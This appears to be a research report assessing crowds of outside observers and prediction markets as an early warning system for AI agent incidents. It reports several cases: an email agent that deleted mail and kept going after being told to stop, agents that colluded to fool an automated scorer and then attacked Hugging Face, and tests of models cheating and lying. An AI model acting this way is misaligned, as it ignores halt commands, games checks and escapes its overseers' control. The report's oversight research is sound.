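# Crowds of outside observers as an early warning system for AI agent misbehaviour

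## What the system is and what it is meant to catch

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. Companies and private users let agents sort email, write software and browse the web, sometimes for hours at a time. Agents occasionally do things that nobody asked for or that someone explicitly forbade. The usual safeguards are the person who set the task, staff who check the work, and software that reads the agent's record and flags suspicious behaviour. A crowd of outside observers would be a further safeguard. Its members would watch the agents without taking part in their work, and each would forecast how likely trouble is. When the combined forecast met a set rule, it would trigger an alarm for someone who can pause the agent.

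Nobody appears to have published a trial of the whole system. The evidence is about its parts: crowds that forecast what people and companies will do, people who judge AI systems, spectators of agent projects, and software monitors. The main uncertainty throughout this report is how far results about the parts apply to the whole.

### From instruction to harm

A simple loop turns a language model into an agent. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes this loop in the AI Village, a project in which a charity gives a group of agents their own computers and a shared chat, and streams what they do to the public. A server sends the model a prompt containing its situation, its stored notes and the latest events. The model replies with an action, such as a click or a typed command. The server performs the action, takes a screenshot and sends a new prompt. A run is one attempt at one task,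 together with the record that this loop leaves.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, define drift as "divergence from an explicit reference", which can be a goal, a plan or a policy. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) uses a narrower reference, the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. In both cases the reference has to be in writing, because without one an observer who reports drift is reporting only that the agent surprised them. An incident is a harmful or forbidden act by an agent that meets a definition written beforehand.

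A case from February 2026 runs through all the stages in a few minutes. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had connected her inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. According to her account, which the programmer Simon Willison reposted (Willison (2026) also describes her screenshots), it went like this:

- **Departure.** Yue had told the agent to suggest what to delete and to do nothing until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. The real one was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent shortens its working memory to make room, and the instruction dropped out.
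- **Growth.** The agent searched for 20 messages, then wrote a command to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list, then a loop to continue until all the old mail was gone. Yue asked what was going on at 6:00 pm, and at 6:03 she typed "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on.
- **Harm.** Mail disappeared, and Yue ran to the computer to halt the agent by hand.

Even in this case, the accounts differ. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records an attempt to delete her emails. A bet that "the agent will wipe the inbox" could be settled differently depending on which account is used.

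Other cases unfold over days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were taking a hacking test, and many had received impossible tasks by mistake. They looked for ways to cheat, found a way to communicate with one another on 8 July 2026, and worked together to fool the automated scorer. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 700 of them had joined the attack.

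Drift can also end without incident. In the AI Village, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro spent weeks acting on the theory that a hostile adversary had sabotaged its computer. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) recounts how, in a single afternoon, the other agents talked Gemini down, its own network tests disproved the theory, and it issued a formal retraction. An observer would have been right to warn of drift but wrong to warn of harm.

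Gradual change is harder to see. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes agents with long-term memory that drift from intended behaviour over hundreds or thousands of interactions, with no detectable anomaly at any single step. In simulations, the divergence became large after about 1,000 interactions, a figure the survey gives only as an order of magnitude. If the description is right, observers who see only the latest few steps will miss this drift, however good their judgement is.

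### Who counts as an observer

An observer can see what an agent does but cannot instruct it, change its surroundings or reward it. Any of these powers would compromise the forecast, because the observer could use it to bring about the event they predicted.

The AI Village has had people in nearly every role close to that of an outside observer, which makes the boundaries easier to draw. From April to August 2025, any viewer could write in the agents' chat. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes visitors who got agents to make video games, watch cat videos and teach mathematics in Spanish. These visitors were users, since they gave the agents things to do. The project's staff are operators, who set the goals, send perhaps one to four steering messages a week and can pause everything. When staff approve or refuse an agent's request to contact an outsider, they act as reviewers with a veto.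 A paid reviewer with a stop button is in the same position. Such a reviewer may see the same things as an observer, but halting a run removes the outcome that would have shown whether the reviewer's worry was justified. The other agents in the chat also watch, but they constantly influence one another.

After staff closed the chat to viewers, those who kept watching were close to true observers. In *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, Kozobarich and Horwitz describe watching for many hours as enthusiasts with no tie to the project. They documented Gemini's reports of imaginary software bugs and how other agents came to accept them. Viewers still have some contact with the agents, since they occasionally email one or volunteer for a task it cannot do. A system that pays people for forecasts would have to block such contact or at least log it.

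Moltbook, a Reddit-style social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, invited the public to watch. Its homepage read "A Social Network for AI Agents. Humans welcome to observe" (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*). Within three weeks the site reported over 2.8 million registered agents, although only 32,644 authors posted in its first eleven days. The Center for AI Safety's *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior* lists posts that alarmed spectators, including proposals for a language that humans could not follow, but adds that nobody could be sure whether agents, pranksters or owners were behind them. *Mind Viruses* (2026) later found that some of what looked like ideas spreading from agent to agent was the output of one or a few prolific accounts. Live-streamed projects predate Moltbook. The AI Village began in April 2025,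 and Tekofsky traces it to a suggestion by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo to give 100 agents a computer each and stream everything they did.

Moltbook and the Village have spectators, but a warning system also needs a question with a definite answer and a way to collect the spectators' probability estimates.

### Markets and pools

A prediction market collects observers' forecasts through trade. For example, a contract might pay $1 if a particular agent deletes any email without its owner's approval before the run ends, and nothing otherwise. A price of 12 cents then implies a chance of about 12%. An observer who has read the record and thinks the chance is 30% expects to gain 18 cents on each contract she buys, and her buying pushes the price up. The price can thus be read as the participants' collective prediction, in the terms of *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*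 (2026). *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) describes how this works on Manifold, a site where people trade in a play currency. A program called an automated market maker sets the prices, and the person who opens a market writes the question, may trade in it and rules on the result. Combining those roles is tolerable in a game but would be a conflict of interest in a safety system.

*Prediction Market FAQ* sets out the standard argument for trusting the price, which is that a market cannot stay less accurate than the best available expert for long. If it did, anyone could get rich by betting on the expert's opinion, and those bets would correct the price. The argument assumes that traders have enough money and time to make the correction, but they have very little time when the contract is on a twenty-minute run.

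Members of a forecast pool don't trade. Each member states a probability for the same question, and a formula combines the answers. Suppose five observers of the email agent say 5%, 10%, 10%, 15% and 40%. The average is 16% and the median is 10%, so an alarm set at 15% would sound if the formula used the average but not if it used the median. Some members can be AI systems. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that the open problem is how fast this success declines on other kinds of questions. Whether an agent is about to misbehave is surely one of those other kinds.

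There are already proposals to bet on agents' conduct. Agent Olympiad's *Prediction markets on agent behavior* proposes a tournament of trust games, with bets on whether a given agent will cooperate or defect in its next game and whether a cartel will form. In April 2026 these markets were still a plan. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* asks AI companies and donors to fund markets on the wider subject of AI's effects in general. A live play-money contract, *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?*, has stood at 89%, but its terms say that what counts as an attempt to cause harm will be interpreted liberally. Its price also can't help an operator decide which agent to pause, because the contract only covers whether an incident happens somewhere by 2029.

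Moltbook also prompted a version of the idea based on insurance, in which every agent would need a policy that pays damages if the agent breaks a written contract. The insurer would then have a financial reason to prevent misconduct. But it would have too much leverage over the agent to count as an observer, and the scheme works only if the insurer can outwit the agent.

### Three tasks that look alike

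People use "early warning" for three jobs, and evidence of skill at one says little about the others.

*Detecting misbehaviour under way* means answering a question whose answer is already in the record, such as "has this agent begun deleting mail without approval?" Wang and colleagues give some reason to think outsiders could help. They had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs, and in 68 of them the record contained evidence against the agent's error before the failure appeared. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7. But the annotator had read each run to the end and knew it had failed, a large advantage over anyone watching live. The sample also included no successful runs, so it cannot show how often similar contradictions appear in work that ends well, and the failures were mostly wrong answers to questions rather than harmful acts.

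*Forecasting misbehaviour in one run* means predicting, before an agent has done anything forbidden, whether it will do so by the end of the run. An alarm needs this kind of forecast, which may be very hard to make. Wang and colleagues cite work by EsfandyariDoulabi, Arkoh and others on software that predicts agent failures. Almost all of the software's apparent skill came from comparing runs at different tasks, which only required distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones. Early predictions of which of two runs at the same task would fail were close to chance.

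*Forecasting a rate across many runs* means estimating, for example, how many of the next 1,000 inbox runs will include an unapproved deletion. This requires knowing which tasks are dangerous. A good forecast can help an operator decide whether to give agents access to inboxes at all, or how many reviewers to hire, but not which run to stop.

### How to judge a warning

Forecasts can be scored even when no alarm sounds. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 30% therefore scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If she believes the chance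 is 30% and states *q*, her expected score is 0.3(1 − *q*)² + 0.7*q*², which is smallest when *q* is 0.3. Forecasters don't need to trade to be scored this way. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a test for AI forecasters, does not let them trade in the market and uses its price only as a benchmark.

Neither calibration nor a decent Brier score guarantees a useful alarm. Suppose five of 100 runs contain an incident, and an alarm sounds whenever a forecast exceeds 50%. Ann gives every run 5%, so her forecasts never set off the alarm. Ben gives 60% to six runs, four of which go wrong, and 1% to the other 94, one of which goes wrong, so his forecasts catch four of the five incidents and raise two false alarms.

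| | Average Brier score | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.0475 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 95 |
| Ben | 0.0235 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 95 |

Ann is perfectly calibrated but never warns anybody. Her score still looks respectable, because almost any low forecast scores well when incidents are rare (always forecasting 0% would score 0.05).

The table shows two of the four measures for judging any warning system. The hit rate is the share of runs with an incident that set off the alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of runs without an incident that set it off. Both depend on the alarm threshold. If only one run in a thousand contained an incident, Ben's hit rate and false alarm rate of about 2% would produce about 26 false alarms for every correct one.

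The third is lead time, the interval between the alarm and the incident. In the runs where Wang and colleagues could measure it, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through. The median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run, but only 5.5 steps. In one run, an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, and at that pace 5.5 steps last a little over a minute. Human observers could hardly read the record in that time, let alone trade on it. A crowd would have had time to respond to the Hugging Face attack, where almost three days passed between the first contact among agents and the break-in, but not to the incident with Yue's inbox.

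The last measure is cost, which includes observers' pay, the operator's time spent on false alarms, and work stopped unnecessarily. Alexander estimates that hiring a team of proven human forecasters for a problem costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. The AI Village runs more than 15 agents for 20 hours a week, producing over 300 agent-hours of material, and Binksmith concedes that the staff never look into a great deal of it. The project's budget of about $10,000 a month covers computing and infrastructure, so observers would be an additional expense.

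## How well crowds predict what people and organisations will do

People have long done work like the observer's, but with humans instead of AI agents, and researchers have tested how well they do it. Viewers have tried to tell from security footage whether a fight was about to start, lay people have guessed which defendants would reoffend, academics have forecast the results of experiments, and employees have bet on whether their own companies would meet deadlines.

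### Spotting trouble on camera

Troscianko, Holmes and colleagues (2004), in *What happens next?*, showed 100 scenes from British security cameras to 50 professional observers and 50 students with no experience. Eighteen scenes led to a fight or vandalism, 18 looked much the same but led to nothing, and 64 showed ordinary street life. Viewers rated each scene on a six-point scale. According to Crundall and Eyre-Jackson, in *Predicting criminal incidents on the basis of non-verbal behaviour*, each clip ran for 15 seconds, stopped before any crime and stayed frozen on its last frame for another five seconds. On the 36 scenes that led to crime or resembled those that did, the professionals classified 69.5% correctly and the students 72%, where guessing would get 50%. Gestures and body position were the most useful cues. Experience may help more than these figures suggest, because the professionals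 were mostly men and a follow-up experiment did not rule out that women are better at the task.

Later results are weaker. In a 2011 experiment by Grant and Williams, 12 camera operators got 55.5% of 24 clips right and 12 other people got 46.5%. Crundall and Eyre-Jackson, who describe this experiment, suspected that the frozen final frame mattered because it gives novices time to find what an experienced viewer would have caught live. They showed 20 clips from Nottingham to 30 police officers and 30 members of the public. Half the viewers saw the last frame for three seconds and the other half saw a black screen. The two groups did equally well with the frozen frame, while the police seemed to do better with the black screen, though the evidence was marginal (p = 0.078). If the effect is real, it should help amateurs watching agents, because they can reread a log.

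Viewers in the Nottingham experiment correctly predicted 73% of the crimes, but they also predicted a crime in 35% of the clips that didn't end in one. At those rates, they would raise about 47 false alarms for every correct one if one clip in 100 ended in a crime, rather than half. Police officers were much more likely than the public to predict a crime, whether or not one was coming. Crundall and Eyre-Jackson suggest that officers may have learned on the job to prefer many false alarms to one missed assault.

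These scores are for individual viewers, so pooling their judgments might have given better results. The clips ended just before the first punch, so even perfect predictions would have given only a few seconds' warning.

### Judging from a file

Observers of an AI agent would mostly be reading, so the courts are a closer comparison. Judges in the United States often see a risk score from software such as COMPAS, which estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared the predictions of 400 people recruited online with those of COMPAS. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants' sex, age, current charge and earlier offences, and guessed whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) reports that the participants were 62% accurate,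 against 65% for COMPAS. Inverse's *Common Computer Program Is Just as Bad as People at Predicting Recidivism* gives 67% for the participants, which is probably the accuracy of their pooled answers. If so, pooling added about five percentage points and made untrained people slightly more accurate than the software.

Lin and colleagues suspected that the set-up had flattered the humans. Participants learned after every guess whether they had been right, almost half of the defendants did reoffend, and the descriptions contained little except the most predictive facts. The researchers varied all three conditions in new experiments with 645 people, who made 32,250 forecasts and earned more for better Brier scores. This is how often the yes-or-no predictions were right for the Florida defendants whom Dressel and Farid had used:

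| | Any rearrest (48% of defendants) | Rearrest for a violent crime (11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people who learned each outcome | 64% | 83% |
| Lay people who did not | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Always predicting "no rearrest" | 52% | 89% |

(The top row counts only each person's last ten answers, after they had had time to learn.)

Feedback made little difference when the event was common, but when it was rare, people without feedback did far worse than someone who always predicted that it wouldn't happen. They expected too much violence even though Lin and colleagues had repeatedly told them the true rate, and only seeing the outcomes brought estimates down.

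COMPAS doesn't beat the "always no" rule in the right-hand column either, so Lin and colleagues also tested whether people could rank defendants by risk. They used other groups of offenders and added facts to the descriptions, including details about work and drinking. In one group, 9% went back to prison. The half that participants considered riskiest contained 58% of those who went back, compared with the 50% expected in a random half. The riskiest half contained 74% when ranked by an existing scoring tool and 80% when ranked by the researchers' own statistical model. The extra facts improved the model's predictions but barely improved the participants' predictions.

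If observers all overstate the danger, an operator can correct for this by setting the alarm threshold higher. Poor ranking is a worse problem, because no threshold will separate the dangerous runs from the safe ones. However, Lin and colleagues scored each person's ranking separately and then averaged the scores. They acknowledge that a crowd's combined ranking is often better than its typical member's, so pooling the rankings might have closed some of the gap.

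### What a crowd adds to its members

DellaVigna and Pope (2017) show the effect of pooling forecasts more clearly in *Predicting Experimental Results*. They had nearly 10,000 online workers press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, under 18 versions of the instructions that offered different rewards or encouragement. They then showed 208 academics the average score in three versions and asked them to forecast the other 15. The typical academic missed by 169 points. The average of all 208 forecasts missed by 93 points, about 5% of a normal score, and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasters.

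Small crowds achieved most of this gain. Averages of forecasts from five randomly chosen academics missed by 114 points, and averages from 20 missed by 99. *Policy choice and the wisdom of crowds* asked 863 academics about experiments in four countries. Individuals picked the more effective of two policies 65% of the time, and crowds of 30 picked it 86% of the time.

Individual forecasters sometimes beat the crowd's average. In DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, 37% of the academics did so on a typical version of the task, and on several versions a majority did. They were rarely the same people from one version to the next, so nobody could have known in advance whose forecast to use.

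The reason the average does well is a piece of algebra that holds for any group and any question. Let *y* be the outcome (1 or 0), *f* each member's forecast and *m* the mean of the forecasts. Then

(*m* − *y*)² = mean of (*f* − *y*)² − mean of (*f* − *m*)²

In words, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the variance of the forecasts. To see why, write each member's error as (*f* − *m*) + (*m* − *y*) and square it. The cross term disappears when you average over the group, because the distances from the mean cancel out. Suppose three observers say 10%, 30% and 50%, and the event happens:

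| Forecast | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| **Mean** | **0.517** | **0.027** |

The average forecast of 30% has a squared error of 0.49, which is the members' average squared error of 0.517 minus 0.027. The difference would also have been 0.027 if the event had not happened. So the average forecast's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error, and it is smaller whenever the members disagree. An individual member can still do better than the average forecast, as the one who said 50% does here.

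### Errors that everyone shares

Suppose the same three observers would have forecast 50%, 70% and 90%, but all read a reassuring summary that lowered each forecast by 40 percentage points. Without the summary, their average would have been 70%, with a squared error of 0.09. With it, the average is 30% and the squared error is 0.49. The forecasts are equally spread out in both cases, so averaging reduces the error by 0.027 either way, but it doesn't correct the 40-point shift. Adding a thousand more people who had read the same summary wouldn't correct it either.

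When forecasters share some of their errors, adding more forecasters can reduce the crowd's error only so far. If members' errors average out to zero over many questions, each with variance *s*², and any two members' errors have correlation *r*, then the average of *n* forecasts has an expected squared error of *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*). With a correlation of 0.3, five members reduce the error to 0.44*s*² and twenty to about 0.34*s*², but it never falls below 0.30*s*², however large the crowd. In DellaVigna and Pope's results, error similarly falls steeply up to five forecasters and improves very little after twenty. Their statistical model includes an error shared by all forecasters for each version of the task. This shared error was largest for a version with very low pay, the only one where the average forecast was off by more than 200 points.

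Many of the errors that forecasters share in this literature come from optimism. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects and found that people overestimate treatment effects, although the average forecast is still quite predictive. Recruiting different kinds of people does not always correct this. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and lay people forecast the effects of seven pro-mask messages, and all three groups overestimated them.

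Crowds have also failed to pick the best of many options. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), by Milkman and colleagues, tested 54 programmes for getting people to the gym on 61,000 participants. About 45% of the programmes increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%, but impartial judges could not predict which would work best. *Social experiments and the often-neglected role of theory* (2023) points out that effects can be hard to detect even in a study of that size. If the programmes hardly differ, their order is partly luck, so the failure may not be entirely the judges' fault. DellaVigna and Pope's academics had an easier job, because they had three results to start from and the versions ranged from no bonus to generous pay.

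*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found that behavioural scientists were consistently no better than simple heuristics and models at predicting behaviour, and often worse. Anyone who pays a crowd to watch agents should therefore compare its predictions with a simple baseline, such as the past rate of incidents on the same type of task. If the crowd is no more accurate, the operator can use the baseline instead and avoid paying for the crowd.

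Forecasts of whether published findings will replicate allow this kind of check, and they concern yes-or-no events, as an alarm would. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, gave participants the original papers, the plans for the new studies and two weeks to trade. Sixteen of the 28 findings replicated. The markets called 18 correctly, and so did the average answer in a survey of the same people, while someone who said "yes" every time would have got 16. The markets' Brier score was 0.22. A person who knew only the overall success rate of 57%, and gave that as the forecast for every finding, would have scored about 0.245. (Nobody did know the rate in advance, and the markets on average expected 70%.)

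The sample is small, and the markets did much better in the second round than in the first. Earlier projects were more successful. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite pooled data from Gordon and others in which markets were right 73% of the time and surveys 66%, though both overestimated the replication rate by more than ten percentage points. Even in those data, a rule based only on whether the original result was statistically strong came fairly close to the markets. Its correlation with the outcomes was 0.46, compared with 0.58 for market prices.

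Performance can also vary between topics. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* reports results from human-only markets on five findings in each of three fields. The average gap between price and outcome was 0.38 in psychology, 0.41 in economics and 0.54 in sociology. Always answering 50% would have given a gap of 0.50 in each field. With only five findings per field, these differences could easily be chance, but an operator who tests a crowd on one type of task shouldn't assume that the result holds for another.

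### Bets on organisations

Company markets come closer to an early warning, since employees often trade on whether something will go wrong with work in progress. In the best-known example, Gerhard Ortner's market at Siemens in Austria in the late 1990s, employees traded on whether a software project would meet its deadline. Prices pointed to a delay while the official planning tools still showed the project on time, and the project was late. This single case doesn't show how often such a market would give a false alarm.

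Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, offer broader evidence from Google, Ford and an anonymous third firm. They expected difficulties because company markets have few traders, weak rewards and participants with ulterior motives. *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015), a summary of their paper, reports that the markets showed some biases but still beat the alternative forecasting methods. Comparing the markets with those alternatives is a fairer test than most in this field, because a company only has to choose the best method available.

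Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found that prices in Google's prediction markets leaned towards good news for the company, especially on days when its shares were rising. New employees were among the optimists. People who sat within a few feet of each other tended to trade alike, so ten traders from one corner of an office may have provided far fewer than ten independent opinions. Observers of AI agents could share errors in the same way if they use the same chat channel.

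Employees could also hear about a project from the people working on it, which outside observers could not. Traders in public markets on organisations' decisions are closer to outside observers. In May 2026, after an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship, traders on Polymarket put the chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year at 19%. By 1 June, the price was 5%, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*. The epidemiologist Bill Hanage told the magazine that such bets give some indication of how the public feels. The first headlines would have set off an alarm with a 15% threshold. New information can justify a brief rise, so the alarm would not necessarily have been a mistake, but an operator would need to decide beforehand whether to act on the peak or wait for prices to settle.

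### What carries over to agents

The averaging identity also applies to forecasts about agents, although how much averaging reduces error depends on how much observers disagree. Findings about who forecasts well probably carry over too. DellaVigna and Pope found that academic rank, citations and experience in the relevant field did not make people more accurate, but accuracy on some questions helped to predict accuracy on the rest. The top fifth of students chosen in this way beat the academics by 15%. DellaVigna and Vivalt also found no benefit from expertise in a field, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. An operator would do better to recruit widely, score everyone on finished runs and keep the best forecasters than to hire on credentials.

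Lay people may also be more useful for ranking runs than for scoring each one. In the key-pressing experiment, online workers guessed the scores less accurately than academics did, but their average forecast ranked the 15 versions almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.95 compared with 0.83 for the academics. A ranking is enough for reviewers who only have time to inspect ten runs out of a hundred. This advantage may not hold for agents' logs, because people ranked defendants badly when the files were detailed, and logs are usually far more detailed than a paragraph about a defendant.

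Much of the skill in these studies comes from recognising familiar motives. Someone watching a street at night has a lifetime's experience of angry people and knows what a raised arm can mean. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's email wasn't angry and had nothing to gain. It had lost an instruction during compaction, when its memory was shortened. Looking for bad intentions wouldn't have helped an observer predict this, but someone who knew how compaction works might have worried on learning that the inbox was large. Studies of AI systems, rather than of street fights, are needed to show whether people can learn to read agents this way.

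Speed is also a problem, though perhaps a smaller one than the two-week replication markets suggest. DellaVigna and Pope designed their survey to take 15 minutes for 15 forecasts, or about a minute each. An agent working at the speed of the 22-minute run described earlier would take four or five actions in that minute. People who already know the task could just about keep up, but they would have a growing log to read, while the academics in the survey had only a short description.

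The biggest obstacle to applying these results to AI agents is that the events in the studies were common. Half of the Nottingham clips led to a crime, 48% of the Florida defendants were rearrested and 57% of the findings replicated. If one agent run in a thousand contains an incident, an operator would need about 30,000 runs to test a crowd on 30 incidents. The operator could use fewer runs by training and testing observers on a set of old runs in which incidents are much more frequent, but if every third run in that set went wrong, observers would probably expect the same from live agents. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, people learned how often to expect trouble from the outcomes they saw, and largely ignored the rate they were told. The operator would therefore have to mix in many more uneventful runs or adjust the forecasts afterwards.

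## How well people predict and oversee AI systems

No forecasting site or tournament appears to have run a trial that scored outside observers' forecasts of incidents involving an AI agent. The closest example is a set of play-money bets on a chatbot playing a video game. Other evidence comes from tests in which AI systems tried to predict how a model would behave, and from experiments in which people checked an agent's work. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack have also described what they got wrong about it.

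### Bets on a live agent

Claude Plays Pokémon is a public stream in which Anthropic's model Claude tries to finish the game Pokémon Red. About 110 people traded on Manifold's *What will happen during the fourth run of Claude Plays Pokemon?* (2025), which offered dozens of yes-or-no questions, such as whether Claude would reach Lavender Town before step 55,000. Much like outside observers, the traders could watch the agent live but had no control over the game.

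Almost all the questions were about progress, though. An earlier market on the same stream, Manifold's *What will happen during the first run of Claude Plays Pokemon?* (2025), had an answer about misconduct ("Claude goes on strike or sabotages its run") among many about badges and levels. Nobody seems to have compared the prices with the outcomes, so the markets show that spectators will bet on a live agent, but not whether they predict its behaviour accurately.

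The prices tended to move together. At one point Manifold traders gave Claude a 73% chance of winning four gym badges, a 71% chance of entering a particular gym and an 81% chance of standing next to a sleeping Snorlax, a monster that blocks the road. After only about 2,000 units of further trading, those chances had fallen to 37%, 24% and 32%. All three events depended on Claude getting further into the game, so a single judgement that the run was stalling could explain every fall. Testing a crowd on 20 questions about one run may therefore reveal only as much about its accuracy as one or two independent questions would.

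Some of the trading was closer to detection than to forecasting. One trader put 650 units on Claude entering a tunnel before step 40,000, then told the market's creator that the bet should pay out because Claude was there at step 38,000. A price that jumps because traders have already seen the event gives no early warning. The stream later went down for several days, and when it returned Claude had left the tunnel and reached another city. The creator settled some bets by inferring that Claude must have passed through one town to reach the next, and others from the developer's logs.

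Five forecasters on Metaculus' *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025) gave a median date of 13 July 2025 and only a 4.9% chance that Claude would need longer than the end of the year. By the time eight people had answered, the estimate had moved past 31 December. Groups this small are weak evidence, but larger markets about people show similar optimism. *Crowds Believe in You* found that traders overestimate how often people achieve their own goals, even though most of the observers' purchases came from strangers. Outcomes that the person would not want were, if anything, priced too low. If observers are as optimistic about AI agents, they will underestimate the risk of incidents. Lin and colleagues found the opposite bias when lay people guessed which defendants would turn violent, so an operator can't assume that a crowd will err in a particular direction.

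The AI Village also has a forecasting project, in which the agents themselves made the forecasts. AI Digest's *Forecast the abilities and effects of AI* (2025) describes how they spent three days dealing with software bugs while trying to enter their predictions about AI in a shared spreadsheet.

### Predicting a model from its record

Observers would have to predict what a system will do next from a record of what it has done. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) tested this kind of prediction in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*. They gave readers one record of a small language model answering a question, including its written reasoning. They then asked whether the model would give the same answer if it ran again, and which parts of the question would change the answer if removed. To check the predictions, they ran the model ten times on each version of the question.

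The readers were two much larger AI models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the results apply to people only by analogy. Levy and colleagues argue that people read these records in the same way, by taking the words in their ordinary sense without having learned how the particular model uses them. For comparison, the researchers trained a copy of the small model on records whose outcomes they knew. These are the rank correlations between predictions and outcomes for one of the small models, Qwen3.5-2B, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance:

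| | Will it repeat its answer? | Which parts of the question matter? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Trained forecaster | 0.74 | 0.65 |

Training made a large difference, especially to the first task, but the skill transferred poorly to new kinds of question. Levy and colleagues trained forecasters for another small model on two kinds of question and tested them on a third. The forecasters' correlations for repeated answers were between 0.01 and 0.24. If people learn in a similar way, an operator should have observers practise on records of the same agent doing the same kind of work.

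Reading more of the record helps with some tasks more than others. When the researchers hid the model's reasoning and showed the forecaster only the question and the answer, the forecaster's score fell from 0.57 to 0.32 on the first task but barely changed on the second (0.72 to 0.71). The untrained readers also did well at a third task, judging whether the model had relied on a hint in the question. Claude scored 0.77, compared with 0.80 for the best trained forecaster. A hint is easy to spot in the text, but readers have to infer how often the model would change its answer because a single record doesn't show it.

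None of these tasks involved misconduct. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, came closer with nine existing tests, most of them about bad behaviour such as cheating, lying under pressure and breaking policy. They measured how often 12 models behaved in the relevant way in many different situations, and compared several methods of predicting those rates:

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with actual rates |
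|---|---|
| The model itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| An AI analyst that had seen the model's record in other situations | 0.28 |
| The average behaviour of other models in the same situation | 0.53 |

The last method ignores the particular model, yet it did much better than an analyst that had studied the model's record. It does have the advantage of using results from other models, which somebody must first run through the same situation. An operator who already has records of similar agents doing similar tasks can get this baseline with almost no extra work.

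Neither method was reliable on the two tests that measured policy violations by agents. The analyst's predictions had correlations of −0.12 and 0.22, and the average of the other models had correlations of −0.09 and 0.38. Models differ more from one another on these tests, so the average is less useful for predicting how any one model behaves. The analyst did far better on lying under pressure, with a correlation of 0.66, which suggests that skill at predicting one kind of misconduct is poor evidence of skill at predicting another.

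Asking the agent would not solve the problem. The rate of harmful behaviour is about 15 percentage points lower in models' reports about themselves than in their reports about AI agents in general. Observers who relied on an agent's account of its own plans would all share this bias.

All these predictions were about rates across many attempts, not about which run would go wrong.

### Checking an agent's work

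Experiments with people have concentrated on detecting mistakes that an agent has already made. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in two others a mistake made it fail an automatic check. The other two tasks had a silent defect, where the code passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had warned everyone that the check covered only basic functionality.

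Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which there were results. The success rate was 8% on the hardest task and 75% on the billing task. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If these results hold more widely, operators should recruit observers who know the agent's type of work rather than people who use agents a lot.

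Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their success. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that their solution met every requirement. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. After they saw their results, their success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, but their confidence hardly changed. The improvement is encouraging for training observers on finished runs, though some of it may have come from getting used to the tasks.

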